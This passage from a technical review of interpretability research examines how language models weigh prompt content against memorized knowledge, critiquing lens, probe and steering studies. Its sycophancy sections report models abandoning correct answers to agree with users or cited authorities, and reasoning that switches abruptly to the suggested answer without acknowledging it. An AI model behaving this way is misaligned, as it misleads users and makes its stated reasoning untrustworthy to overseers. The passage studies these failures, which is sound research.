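A wrong answer may also come from the prompt rather than from memory. The paper's main example is the question "How many episodes in season 5 of Curse of Oak Island?" The gold answer, "111", ranks high in the middle layers, but the model outputs "5". Ma and colleagues attribute the error to memorized knowledge, but "5" appears in the question, so an attention head that copies words from the prompt could produce it without recalling any fact about the series.

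Two tests would help show whether the model remembered "5" or copied it from the question. If it also answers "5" without a document or a season number in the question, memory becomes a plausible source. If changing the question to "season 6" changes the answer to "6", the model is copying. The gold answer may also be wrong, since a television season with 111 episodes would be unusually long. Qwen2.5, another of the paper's models, splits numbers into single digits, so a high rank for the first token of "111" would only be a high rank for "1".

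The paper's opening example is more likely to be a real conflict. A model answers that Britain's right-to-buy housing scheme started in 1979, although the document gives 1980. But Ma and colleagues show no trajectory for this example.

### What a first rank midway is worth

A gold answer does not rank first among the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary by chance, so the lens must have picked up something from the prompt. It is harder to tell whether the lens picked up the answer or just a prominent word of the right type.

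Up to 32 different tokens can rank first across the layers of a 32-layer model, and a case counted even if the answer led at only one layer. Ma and colleagues don't report how often other words from the document also rank first. For the Oak Island question, the obvious comparison is with other numbers in the same article. If those numbers rank first in the middle layers about as often as the gold answer does, the middle layers contain a set of candidates, and the late layers select one, sometimes the wrong one.

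The 128 flips at the last layer need a separate check, because that is the only layer where the logit lens agrees exactly with the model. The lens could wrongly rank the gold answer first at layer 31, and that error would disappear at layer 32. As described, the method also applies the output matrix directly to the middle-layer vector, without the final normalization. If Ma and colleagues left that step out, the normalization's learned factors for each entry could change the ranking at the end even if the last layer added nothing.

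A last-layer flip can still be real, since Dotsinski and colleagues found that the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B contributed about half of both answers' final logits, which is easily enough to change their order. Other flips could come from wording. Several of the paper's sample outputs are full sentences, and if a reply starts with "The", that word displaces the gold answer at the first position even when the sentence later gives it. Using a tuned lens and counting last-layer changes on questions without a conflict would show how many of the 128 flips remain.

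### Correcting the MLP blocks

Ma and colleagues also tested an intervention. Their method runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instruction. It then picks a target token that the full prompt makes more likely in the last layers and that the last layer's heads attend to in the document. For each MLP block whose output $m^{l}$ lowers the target's logit, the method adds the vector

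$$\phi^{l} = -\alpha\,\frac{m^{l}\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w,$$

where $w$ is the target's column in the output matrix. With $\alpha = 1$, this exactly cancels the block's direct effect on the target. Accuracy on Natural Questions was highest at that value.

NQ-Swap is a version of the dataset that replaces the true answer in each document with a plausible false one. On NQ-Swap, the correction raised the share of answers that matched the altered document from 60.7% to 79.3% in Llama 3 8B and from 70.5% to 80.2% in Qwen2.5 7B. These gains are good evidence that the MLP blocks' negative contributions affect the output.

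They are weaker evidence that the blocks restore a memorized answer. A block can lower the score of "1980" without raising "1979", just as two heads in GPT-2 small lower "Google" without recalling "Apple". The method would also raise the target's score on prompts where the target never led, so its success doesn't depend on the target having been overridden.

An older method, context-aware decoding, does almost as well on NQ-Swap without changing any middle layer. It compares the final logits with and without the document and amplifies the difference. In the same tests, it reached 80.1% with Llama 3 8B and 79.4% with Qwen2.5 7B. Ma and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage on the ordinary Natural Questions, where it raised Qwen's accuracy from 69.5% to 72.7%, while context-aware decoding lowered it to 67.3%.

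To check that they had found the right layers, the researchers used causal tracing, which adds noise to the words naming the subject and then restores the original activation at one layer at a time. If restoring a layer makes the target less likely, that layer interferes with it. Their original method found over 70% of the interfering layers that causal tracing identified, but marking half of all layers at random would find about 50%. Causal tracing also restored the whole residual stream, so it can't isolate the effect of the MLP blocks.

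NQ-Swap would allow a more direct test of overriding. One could keep only the questions that a model answers correctly without a document, then follow both the true answer and the substituted one through the layers. Removing late MLP blocks and late attention heads separately, as Halawi and colleagues did with false labels, would show which reverses the lead.

### Opinions that keep the correct option from leading

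Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when that opinion is wrong. Wang and colleagues studied it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. To each question they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a randomly chosen wrong option. Seven models of similar size agreed with the user on an average of 63.7% of questions, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

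This rate includes questions the models couldn't answer anyway. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these questions from the rest. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer immediately, it followed a user's wrong suggestion on 51% of the questions it got right without the suggestion and 73% of those it got wrong. Sycophancy therefore leads the model to abandon many correct answers, but an overall agreement rate overstates how often the suggestion conflicts with memory.

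For the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues plotted the Decision Score, their relative score for the four options, at every layer. In layers 1 to 10, neither the correct option nor the user's option had a clear advantage, with or without the user's opinion in the prompt. The scores diverged at around layers 16 to 19. The correct option pulled ahead when the prompt left out the opinion, but when the prompt included it, the user's option pulled ahead and the correct option never gained a strong lead.

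That is prevention, and Wang and colleagues write that opinions "prevent the emergence of fact-based preferences". Yet they call truth "overridden" in their title and describe a structural override of learned knowledge in the abstract. An opinion does override the truth in the sense that it changes the answer the model would otherwise give, but the word could mislead readers into thinking that the correct option was ahead and then lost.

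However, the curves don't establish prevention for individual questions. Llama still answered many questions correctly despite the user's opinion. In related prompts where the user also claimed some level of expertise, it chose the correct option on 42 to 43% of questions and the user's on 46 to 49%. If the plotted scores average over all questions, the curve for the correct option combines questions where that option wins with questions where it loses. On some of the questions where it loses, the correct option could have a clear lead midway through the layers that the average hides. Separate curves for the questions where the opinion flips the answer would show whether this happens.

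Scoring letters is another limitation. One MMLU question asks what the development of an egg without fertilization is called, and the correct option is "(B) parthenogenesis". The model may represent "parthenogenesis" before it connects the word with B. The opinion could then interfere with the choice of letter, and the scores for A, B, C and D would look the same as if the model had never found the right word.

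### A second stage that arithmetic can explain

Wang and colleagues describe sycophancy as emerging in two stages, first a shift in the preference among the options and then a deeper change in the model's representations. As evidence for the second stage, they report that the KL divergence between the decoded distributions with and without the opinion peaks a few layers after the preference shifts. In Llama, the preference shifts near layer 19 and the divergence peaks near layer 23. In Qwen2.5 7B, the shift is at layer 22 and the peak is at layer 27.

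Such a delay could arise without a second stage. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it depends on the total probability of the four letters. Suppose the odds are 7.4 to 1 for A over B, and the opinion reverses them. If A and B together have 1% of the probability, the reversal adds only about 0.02 bits to the divergence. If they have 99%, it adds about 2.2 bits. The divergence will therefore rise late whenever the model concentrates its probability on the letters late, even if it chose between them earlier.

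The patching experiment also gives little evidence of where the change begins. Wang and colleagues copied Llama's layer-32 activation from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and agreement with the user fell by 36%. Patching in the opposite direction raised agreement to 47%. But layer 32 is the model's last, so copying the complete residual stream there is close to copying the answer itself.

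The numbers fit this reading. If the 36% means percentage points, agreement falls from a starting rate of 46 to 49% to between 10 and 13%. A model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly would choose any particular wrong option 11% of the time without being asked to agree with anyone. The 47% is also close to the rate at which Llama agrees when it reads an opinion in the ordinary way.

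Patching at each layer from 10 to 25 would be more informative. If the effect at the last token first appeared at the layers where the curves diverge, that would support the claim that the opinion acts there. Distinguishing overriding from prevention would still require knowing whether the correct option led before that point on the same question.

### The contest during written reasoning

Each of these trajectories leads to a single token. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer can change from one part of the text to the next, as well as from layer to layer within one run. Each run can use everything the model has already written.

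Feng and colleagues compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning in six models. The suggestion in a prompt was either the user's opinion or the sentence "A Stanford professor suggests that [wrong option] is possibly true". The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model switched to the suggested option on questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion.

| Model | User's opinion, direct answer | User's opinion, after reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct answer | Professor's suggestion, after reasoning |
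|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |

Reasoning reduced agreement in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where agreement increased. Models that agreed less did not always return to their original answer. When Llama reasoned about a question that included a user's opinion, it chose neither its original answer nor the suggested one in 31% of cases, compared with 4% when it answered directly.

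Feng and colleagues trained tuned lenses for the three open models and measured the logit of the original answer minus that of the suggested one. The original answer is the one the model gave to the neutral question, whether or not it was correct, so this score measures a conflict with memory better than one based on the official answer would.

Before the model began reasoning, the pattern resembled Wang and colleagues' results. In Qwen on neutral prompts, the difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply in favor of the original answer. When the prompt contained a suggestion, the final layer already favored the suggested option. Feng and colleagues do not report that the original answer led in the middle layers and then lost in later ones, so their averages are not evidence of overriding within a single run.

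To track the competing answers through the text, they cut each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts. After each part, they added the words "Therefore, the best answer is (" and decoded every layer at the position of the missing letter. This shows which option the model would choose if it had to stop reasoning there.

Feng and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups by the model's answers with and without reasoning. The score moved from the suggested option toward the original one when reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, and the other way when reasoning made the model sycophantic. It stayed on the side of the original answer when both answers were unbiased, and moved further toward the suggestion when both were sycophantic. They conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed when the model reads the prompt.

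Much of this follows from how the groups were defined. A reading before any reasoning should be close to the direct answer, and a reading at the end should be close to the final one. A group defined by a change from the suggested option to the original should therefore start near the suggested option and finish near the original. The new information is the path between those points and the stronger lean toward the suggestion where the answer never changed. The path may look gradual only because it averages over abrupt switches.

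A test without this problem would use questions not sorted by outcome and predict the final answer from the score at an early slice. If the score at the first slice predicted the final answer almost perfectly, the prompt would have largely determined that answer before the reasoning began.

In the group that reasoning made sycophantic, the original answer was ahead at the start and lost by the end, which is a kind of overriding. But this happened over the course of the text, and it can occur even if neither answer overtakes the other between the layers of any one run. Once the model has written a sentence in favor of the user's option, every later run has that sentence in its context.

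The reasoning text doesn't reliably show how the answer changes. When the model corrected a sycophantic answer through reasoning, it most often neither mentioned the suggestion nor examined the suggested option more closely than usual. On factual and mathematical questions where the model ended up agreeing, the most common fault was an abrupt switch, in which the reasoning supported another answer or none and the model then gave the suggested one. A reading taken just before each of these conclusions would show whether the suggested option was already ahead before the text switched to it.

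### Agreement as a response to evidence

The reason a user's opinion reduces support for the correct option depends partly on what sycophancy is. A common explanation is that training on human ratings rewards models for pleasing the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models mostly treat the opinion as information and give it too much weight.

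These explanations suggest different trajectories. If a model computes the correct answer and then defers to the user, its trajectory might show overriding. If it uses the user's opinion as evidence, support for the correct answer might be lower from the point where attention heads bring the opinion in. Neither prediction is strict, because a model could also recall its own answer first and adjust it afterwards.

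Shapira and colleagues measured behavior in GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. Models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When a user and a more credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

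The user's opinion still moved models more than the same claim from an unnamed third person. Earlier results on authority are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues found that claims of expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model, and that "they believe" produced an average of 13.6 points less agreement than "I believe". In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the Stanford professor more than doubled Qwen's agreement on direct answers. The wordings differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference the model responds to.

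To test whether approval matters, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers used a separate task, in which the best choice depended on who received the answer, to check that models could use this information. But both versions of the prompt said that only factual correctness counted, so pleasing the user had no stated benefit. A habit of agreement learned in training might also persist when the user won't see the answer. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that models tailor their answers to the audience, but weaker evidence against the idea that training for approval made them tend to agree.

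The internal evidence comes from removing weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight $w$, Shapira and colleagues estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss $\ell$ on sycophantic answers, which is the same as making those answers less likely:

$$\Delta = -\,w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

They excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, about one weight in ten million. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and new kinds of pressure, while scores on general tasks stayed close to the original. The models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, although no such corrections were used to choose the weights.

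When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, 70 to 85% were the same. The two behaviors therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

The pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from a few examples in the prompt. This suggests that following user opinions and learning labels from examples depend on at least partly different weights, so the late attention heads in Halawi and colleagues' experiments may not also cause sycophancy.

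Making a model less sycophantic can make it less responsive to good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. With a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%, and the suggested answer was right in half of these cases. System prompts and other interventions against sycophancy produced the same trade-off within individual models.

Shapira and colleagues did not measure trajectories, so it is unclear whether the weights they removed override a correct answer that already leads or prevent it from taking the lead. Running a lens on the same questions before and after pruning would help distinguish the two. The weights take part in overriding if the correct option already led midway through the original model and pruning only preserved that lead, and in prevention if the lead appeared only after pruning.

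## Whether a model holds an answer that can be read midway

When the correct answer leads at a middle layer and then loses, saying that the model "held" the answer can mean that a probe can extract it from that layer's activations, that a lens shows it as the leading prediction there, or that later layers depend on it. Each claim can be true while the next is false, and each needs different evidence.

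### Extractable, readable and used

Suppose a model's residual stream has only three entries. The final step uses the first entry as Apple's logit and the second as Google's, and ignores the third. At some middle layer, the third entry is 2 if the prompt is about an Apple product and −2 if it is about a Google product. The table shows four ways the computation could continue from that layer for the iPhone prompt. For the last column, an experimenter sets the first and third entries to zero at the middle layer and reruns the later layers.

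| Status of "Apple" midway | Entries midway | Later layers | Output logits (Apple, Google) | Output after erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractable only | 0, 0, 2 | add 3 to Google | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Extractable and readable | 2, 0, 2 | add 3 to Google and cancel Apple's entry | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Extractable, readable and used | 2, 0, 2 | add 3 to Google | 2, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Extractable and used | 0, 0, 2 | add 3 to Google and copy the third entry into Apple's | 2, 3 | 0, 3 |

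A probe can always extract "Apple" by checking the sign of the third entry. The logit lens shows a tie when the first two entries are both 0, and odds of 7.4 to 1 for "Apple" when the first is 2.

Google wins in all four cases. When the model uses the support for Apple, Google's odds are only 2.7 to 1, and erasing that support raises them to 20 to 1. So an answer can affect the output even if it loses. It can also affect the output without being readable midway, if later layers convert it into a form the lens can decode.

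A linear probe could extract anything the logit lens can read, because the difference between the lens's scores for two words depends on a single direction in the residual stream, but the lens can't read everything a probe could extract. Support for an answer that the lens can read also has a direct route to the output, since each layer adds to the stream. This support goes unused only if later layers cancel it, as the suppression heads in GPT-2 small partly do with copied words.

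For extraction, the main risk is that the probe supplies the answer. A probe trained on many prompts about iPhones could learn that "iPhone" goes with "Apple" even if the model never made the connection. Testing the probe on products not in its training data and comparing its accuracy with a first-layer probe's would reduce this risk. Researchers need to control for lens bias to show that an answer is readable. To show that the model also uses the answer, they need an intervention with a predictable result. For example, replacing "Apple" with "Samsung" midway through the model should make Samsung more likely at the output, while a random change of the same size should not.

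### Rules that only the prompt can supply

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) applied both a probe and a lens to tasks in which the model has no memorized answer. In one task, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times. The demonstrations "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8" and "9 ? 4 = 13" fit plus, but a fourth, "7 ? 2 = 5", fits minus. The model must then solve "6 ? 3". The other task is to translate invented words, again with one demonstration that contradicts the rest.

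The researchers tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without demonstrations, the models got 32 to 42% of the sums and at most 8% of the translations right. Guessing the operator would get about a third of the sums right. Four consistent demonstrations raised accuracy to between 82 and 99% across the two tasks.

A single corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points and by as much as 58, and it still lowered accuracy when seven correct ones surrounded it. In the arithmetic problems that Qwen3-4B newly got wrong, it followed the corrupted operator 81% of the time. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would give 50%, so the model was mostly copying the corrupted demonstration.

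Jiao and colleagues trained a probe for each operator at every layer. When they corrupted one demonstration, the probes for both the correct and the corrupted operator responded, most clearly in the early to middle layers. The researchers conclude that models encode both rules and resolve the conflict later.

However, the probes were trained only to detect whether an operator appeared anywhere in the demonstrations, and a quarter of the positive examples contained it only once. Both probes should therefore respond to a prompt that demonstrates both plus and minus. The result shows that the middle layers carry information about which rules are present, but it doesn't show that the model is preparing two competing answers.

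Under the logit lens, the operators' names had almost no probability until the late layers. With consistent demonstrations, the correct name peaked at 0.62 shortly before the end and finished at 0.53. With one corrupted demonstration, the correct name peaked at 0.52 and the corrupted name at 0.30, at the same point as before, and they finished at 0.39 and 0.22. The two names rose together, with the correct one ahead throughout the main part of the rise. This pattern is more like the joint rise of "Apple" and "Google" than the early lead of correct labels in GPT-J.

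For these readings, the researchers replaced the sum at the end of the prompt with a question about which operation the symbol represents, followed by the choices "plus, minus, multiplication". The accuracy figures come from the original sums, which the models solved by reasoning in writing. The lens therefore shows when a model becomes ready to name the rule. A model solving "6 ? 3" might apply addition at an earlier layer without the lens detecting the word "plus".

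Jiao and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early to middle layers, attend strongly to one demonstration and change their output a lot when that demonstration is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, show the largest drop in direct support for the correct rule over the corrupted one. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on corrupted prompts after removing eight heads of each kind. A relative gain of 11% would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%.

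| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

Removing the selected heads helps, while removing random ones hurts, so the selected heads contribute to the errors. The gains are small in the two larger models, and in Qwen3-4B they stay below 2% whether the researchers remove five, eight or ten heads. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same for both tasks, compared with four of the top 20 vulnerability heads, which suggests that the late, susceptible heads do something more general.

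None of this shows that the model uses what the probes detect. Removing vulnerability heads made the most susceptible late heads less responsive to the corruption, so the early activity affects the later activity in some way. But a head's output contains much more information than whether an operator is present. Erasing only the "minus" probe's direction in the middle layers would test whether that information causes the errors.

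### Facts that appear at the last layer or not at all

Memorized facts may be even harder to read midway than the names of operators. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, used the logit lens to find the earliest layer at which the first token of a correct answer enters the ten highest-ranked tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this token did not enter the top ten before the last layer for 85.9% of 817 questions. Gao calls this "late crystallization" and argues that factual knowledge stays implicit in the residual stream until the final layers suddenly make it explicit.

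The rates differ greatly between models. The table's factual column is based on a subset of 200 questions, and the other column gives the same measure for SST-2, the film-review task.

| Model | Factual answers absent before the last layer | Sentiment labels absent before the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% | 0.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% | 100% |
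| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% | 100% |

The factual questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and Gao included all of them whether or not the model knew the answer. Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer from a list for only 22% of them. Gao's method assigns an answer to the last layer if it never enters the top ten before then, even if it isn't in the top ten there either. The 85.9% therefore mixes facts the model recalls late with facts it doesn't recall at all. Counting only the questions the model answers correctly would separate them.

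Scoring the first token is also a problem because TruthfulQA's reference answers are often whole sentences, which may begin with a word such as "The" whose rank shows nothing about the fact. Scoring this way could also explain a difference Gao found between subjects. Answers to questions about logical falsehoods entered the top ten at layer 22 on average, while no answer about history did so before layer 28. Gao concludes that models can compute some answers early but that memorized ones become available only later. But if the logic answers tend to begin with "Yes" or "No", that alone would make them easier to read early.

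To check whether the logit lens had caused the result, Gao repeated the measurement with a tuned lens and got 85.7%, almost the same as the logit lens's 85.9%. But the lenses differ on which answers are late. They assigned the same layer to 74.9% of the answers. If their classifications were independent, both would still classify an answer as late in 0.859 × 0.857 = 73.6% of cases, so they agree hardly more often than expected by chance.

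The two lenses also disagree on the average layer. Gao's reported means imply that the 14% of answers that do appear early do so around layer 23 under the logit lens and around layer 8 under the tuned lens. Gao trained the tuned lens on 2,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of about two million words, while Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on 65 million tokens, so Gao's may simply be a poor lens. Even a good tuned lens would not settle the matter, because nothing in its training would make it show a correct answer that the model is not going to give.

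Gao also removed the final normalization and found exactly the same distribution of layers. The paper presents this as strong evidence that late crystallization is a property of the residual stream itself. But dividing a vector by its size cannot change the order of its logits, so a rank-based measure had to stay the same unless the normalization's learned factors were also removed.

In most of these models, the logit lens seldom ranks the reference answers to open questions near the top before the end of the network, and this broad finding does hold up. In Qwen2.5-7B, 64.7% of them are still absent when the cutoff is widened from the top ten to the top hundred. The rate of absence varies among transformers, however. Mistral's is under a third of Qwen's, and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B has a rate of 37.3%.

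### Whether visible options make an answer readable sooner

The contrast with sentiment suggests an explanation. A classification task has few labels, and the prompt often shows them, so attention heads can bring them to the last token early and the model then only has to choose among them. To recall a memorized fact, the model has to select from its whole vocabulary. If this is right, facts may have no counterpart to the correct labels that Halawi and colleagues found in middle layers, and stopping a model early on the iPhone prompt would not recover the correct answer.

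This is a hypothesis, and the sentiment results support it less than they seem to. A label counts as early if it enters the top ten, whether or not it beats the other label. A lens that put both "positive" and "negative" in the top ten for every review would produce a rate of 0% without any information about the review. Gao does not give the wording of the sentiment prompt, so it is also unclear whether the prompt displayed the labels. The correct label never appeared early in Pythia or Gemma. Gao excludes these two models because they can't classify reviews without demonstrations, but the same reasoning would exclude every factual question that a model can't answer.

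Other evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues examined retrieval errors in which a document contained the correct answer, and in more than half of these cases that answer ranked first at some layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, none of Gao's 817 answers ranked first before the last layer. The comparison favors the hypothesis, but the two studies used different questions and selected them differently.

The operator task is evidence against this idea. Jiao and colleagues listed "plus", "minus" and "multiplication" in the prompt, and the lens still gave them almost no probability until the late layers. This doesn't directly contradict Gao's result, because a token can be in the top ten with a probability near zero, but it shows that listing the options is not enough to produce a confident early answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, Gao also found a higher rate for MMLU (98.2%) than for TruthfulQA (85.9%). If the MMLU prompts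 listed the four options and Gao scored the letters, the answers appeared late even though the options were visible.

A narrower version of the hypothesis fits more of the results. Perhaps a correct answer is readable early only if the prompt narrows the choice and the weights already link the question to the answer word.

| | Weights link the question to the answer word | Only the prompt supplies the link |
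|---|---|---|
| Prompt shows the possible answers | "positive" for a glowing review: above chance midway in GPT-J | "A" for a glowing review: at chance midway in GPT-J; operators: little probability until late |
| Prompt doesn't show them | factual questions: mostly outside the top ten midway in Qwen2.5-7B | no basis for an answer |

The entries come from different models and use different scores, so the pattern may not hold in a fair comparison. A direct test would ask one model for facts it reliably recalls, once as an open question and once with a list of options such as "Apple, Google, Samsung or Sony". In both versions, it would score the correct company against the same three alternatives at each layer. If the correct company took the lead at an earlier layer with the list, that would show that visible options matter. If it took the lead at the same layer in both versions, facts would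 seem to appear late because they have to outrank the rest of the vocabulary.

### Signals of the conflict itself

A model's activations could indicate that a document contradicts the memorized answer before either answer is readable. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They paired questions from NQ-Swap with documents that either agreed with the memorized answer or contradicted it, then trained a probe at each layer to distinguish the two cases from the activations at the last token before the answer.

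Detection improved from the first layer to the middle layers and then got worse. The decline was clearest for probes on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, which suggests that late blocks add little information about the conflict.

The probe may be detecting odd text rather than a conflict with memory, because the substituted answers in NQ-Swap can make a passage odd in itself. A useful control would be to run the probe on altered documents about facts that the model can't recall. These documents contradict no memorized answer, so a positive result would suggest that the probe detects odd text.

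Zhao and colleagues also tested whether editing middle-layer activations can change whether the model follows the document or its memory. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They selected the features that best predicted which source the model would follow, then subtracted those associated with one source and added those associated with the other. Editing the 13th to 16th of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers toward memory raised the share of memorized answers on NQ-Swap from 26.6% to 47.5%. The opposite edit raised the share of in-context answers from 42.7% to 77.7%. When they edited one layer at a time, the middle layers again worked best.

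These edits show that a change in the middle layers is enough to shift the choice. They are weaker evidence that the model ordinarily makes its choice there. Subtracting the features for one source without adding those for the other made the model give neither answer, so the features probably encode more than a preference between sources.

The depth is still suggestive because Dotsinski and colleagues could read neither answer in the first 15 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model. If the same holds for documents, a model's preference for one source can be influenced before the logit lens can read either answer. A crossover near the output would then result from a choice that began much earlier.

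A single score for this choice has a limit that Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, state as a theorem. Suppose memory contributes an amount $p$ along one direction of the residual stream and the context contributes $c$ along another. A probe that reads a single direction gives

$$\alpha = a\,c + b\,p,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the angle between the probe and each of the two directions. Unless one contribution is zero, infinitely many pairs of values produce the same score. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, for example, a context contribution of 3 against a memory contribution of 1 gives the same score as 7 against 5. The logit difference between Google and Apple has the same weakness, since it can't distinguish two strongly supported answers from two weak ones.

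Islam and colleagues therefore learn two perpendicular directions, one for context and one for memory, using prompts that instruct the model to rely on only one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, they measure how much each source contributes while the model writes an explanation of its answer. On conflicting questions, the activations align more with the context direction as the model approaches its final answer. But the paper reports the two contributions only as shares of their total. Contributions of 3 and 1 give the same shares as 6 and 2, so the shares again don't show how strongly the model represents either source.

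### Which middle-layer contents affect the answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a model can use readable content for one task and not for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages whose language was evident but never named. For a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through.

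Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now named the language as French, and the author it named changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" was readable in all four tasks, but only two of them depended on that representation.

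In the opposite case, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of the line's length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. Information can therefore affect the output without appearing in the lens, and the same information can become readable when the model needs it to answer a question.

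In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that most of what a probe measured had little effect on the model's answer by itself. They built a probe direction for the unstated middle step in each of 90 two-step questions, such as China in a question that only hints at the country. They then split each direction into a combination of up to 25 Jacobian-lens directions, which held 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder that held the rest. Swapping the lens-readable part for another middle step's changed the answer to match on 61% of questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the lens-readable part fixed.

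The evidence is less clear on whether recalling a single fact depends on this lens-readable content, which the paper calls the J-space. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things a model can do without it. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers, scores on multiple-choice MMLU questions and sentiment classification barely changed. But on TriviaQA, where the model must produce a fact without seeing options, the score fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Choosing a fact from a list may therefore need less of this content than producing one, though MMLU and TriviaQA also differ in their questions.

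These experiments don't set a false statement against a memorized fact, so they leave open whether a readable "Apple" affects the answer to the iPhone prompt. The same swap could test this by exchanging the middle-layer directions for "Apple" and "Samsung" while leaving everything that supports "Google" in place. If "Samsung" then gained on "Google" at the output, that would show the model was using the memorized answer even though it didn't output it. The swap would be worth running on both versions of the prompt, because "Apple" could have no effect when the model repeats a sentence but a large effect when the prompt ends with a question about who developed the iPhone.

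## What critical layers suggest about belief bias

Syllogisms can show whether the findings on labels and facts extend to logical inference. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Accuracy averaged 10.8 percentage points higher on congruent items, where logic and believability agree, than on incongruent ones. The gap was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but about 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. Two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct, did better on the incongruent items. More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps.

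### How much of the gap comes from belief

Half of the 160 items use invented words, as in "All blargs are zimons", and the study groups them with the unbelievable conclusions. Its totals imply the following numbers of items:

| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A model that labeled every argument invalid would get 64 of the 82 congruent items right (78%) and 20 of the 78 incongruent ones (26%). The gap would be 52 points, even though believability had no effect on its answers.

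Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this. Its reported precision and recall imply that it accepted 16% of the valid arguments and 2% of the invalid ones. A model that accepted arguments at those rates regardless of their content would have a gap of about 43 points, so belief accounts for only about 4 points of Llama's gap. Gemma 3 27B had the opposite tendency and accepted more than half of the invalid arguments. That alone would produce a gap of about −25 points, so its actual gap of −13.7 includes a belief bias of about 11 points in the usual direction. Over all 14 models, the same calculation accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points.

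Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They compared believable with unbelievable conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments, then averaged the two differences:

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{VB} - A_{VU}) + (A_{IU} - A_{IB})\big].$$

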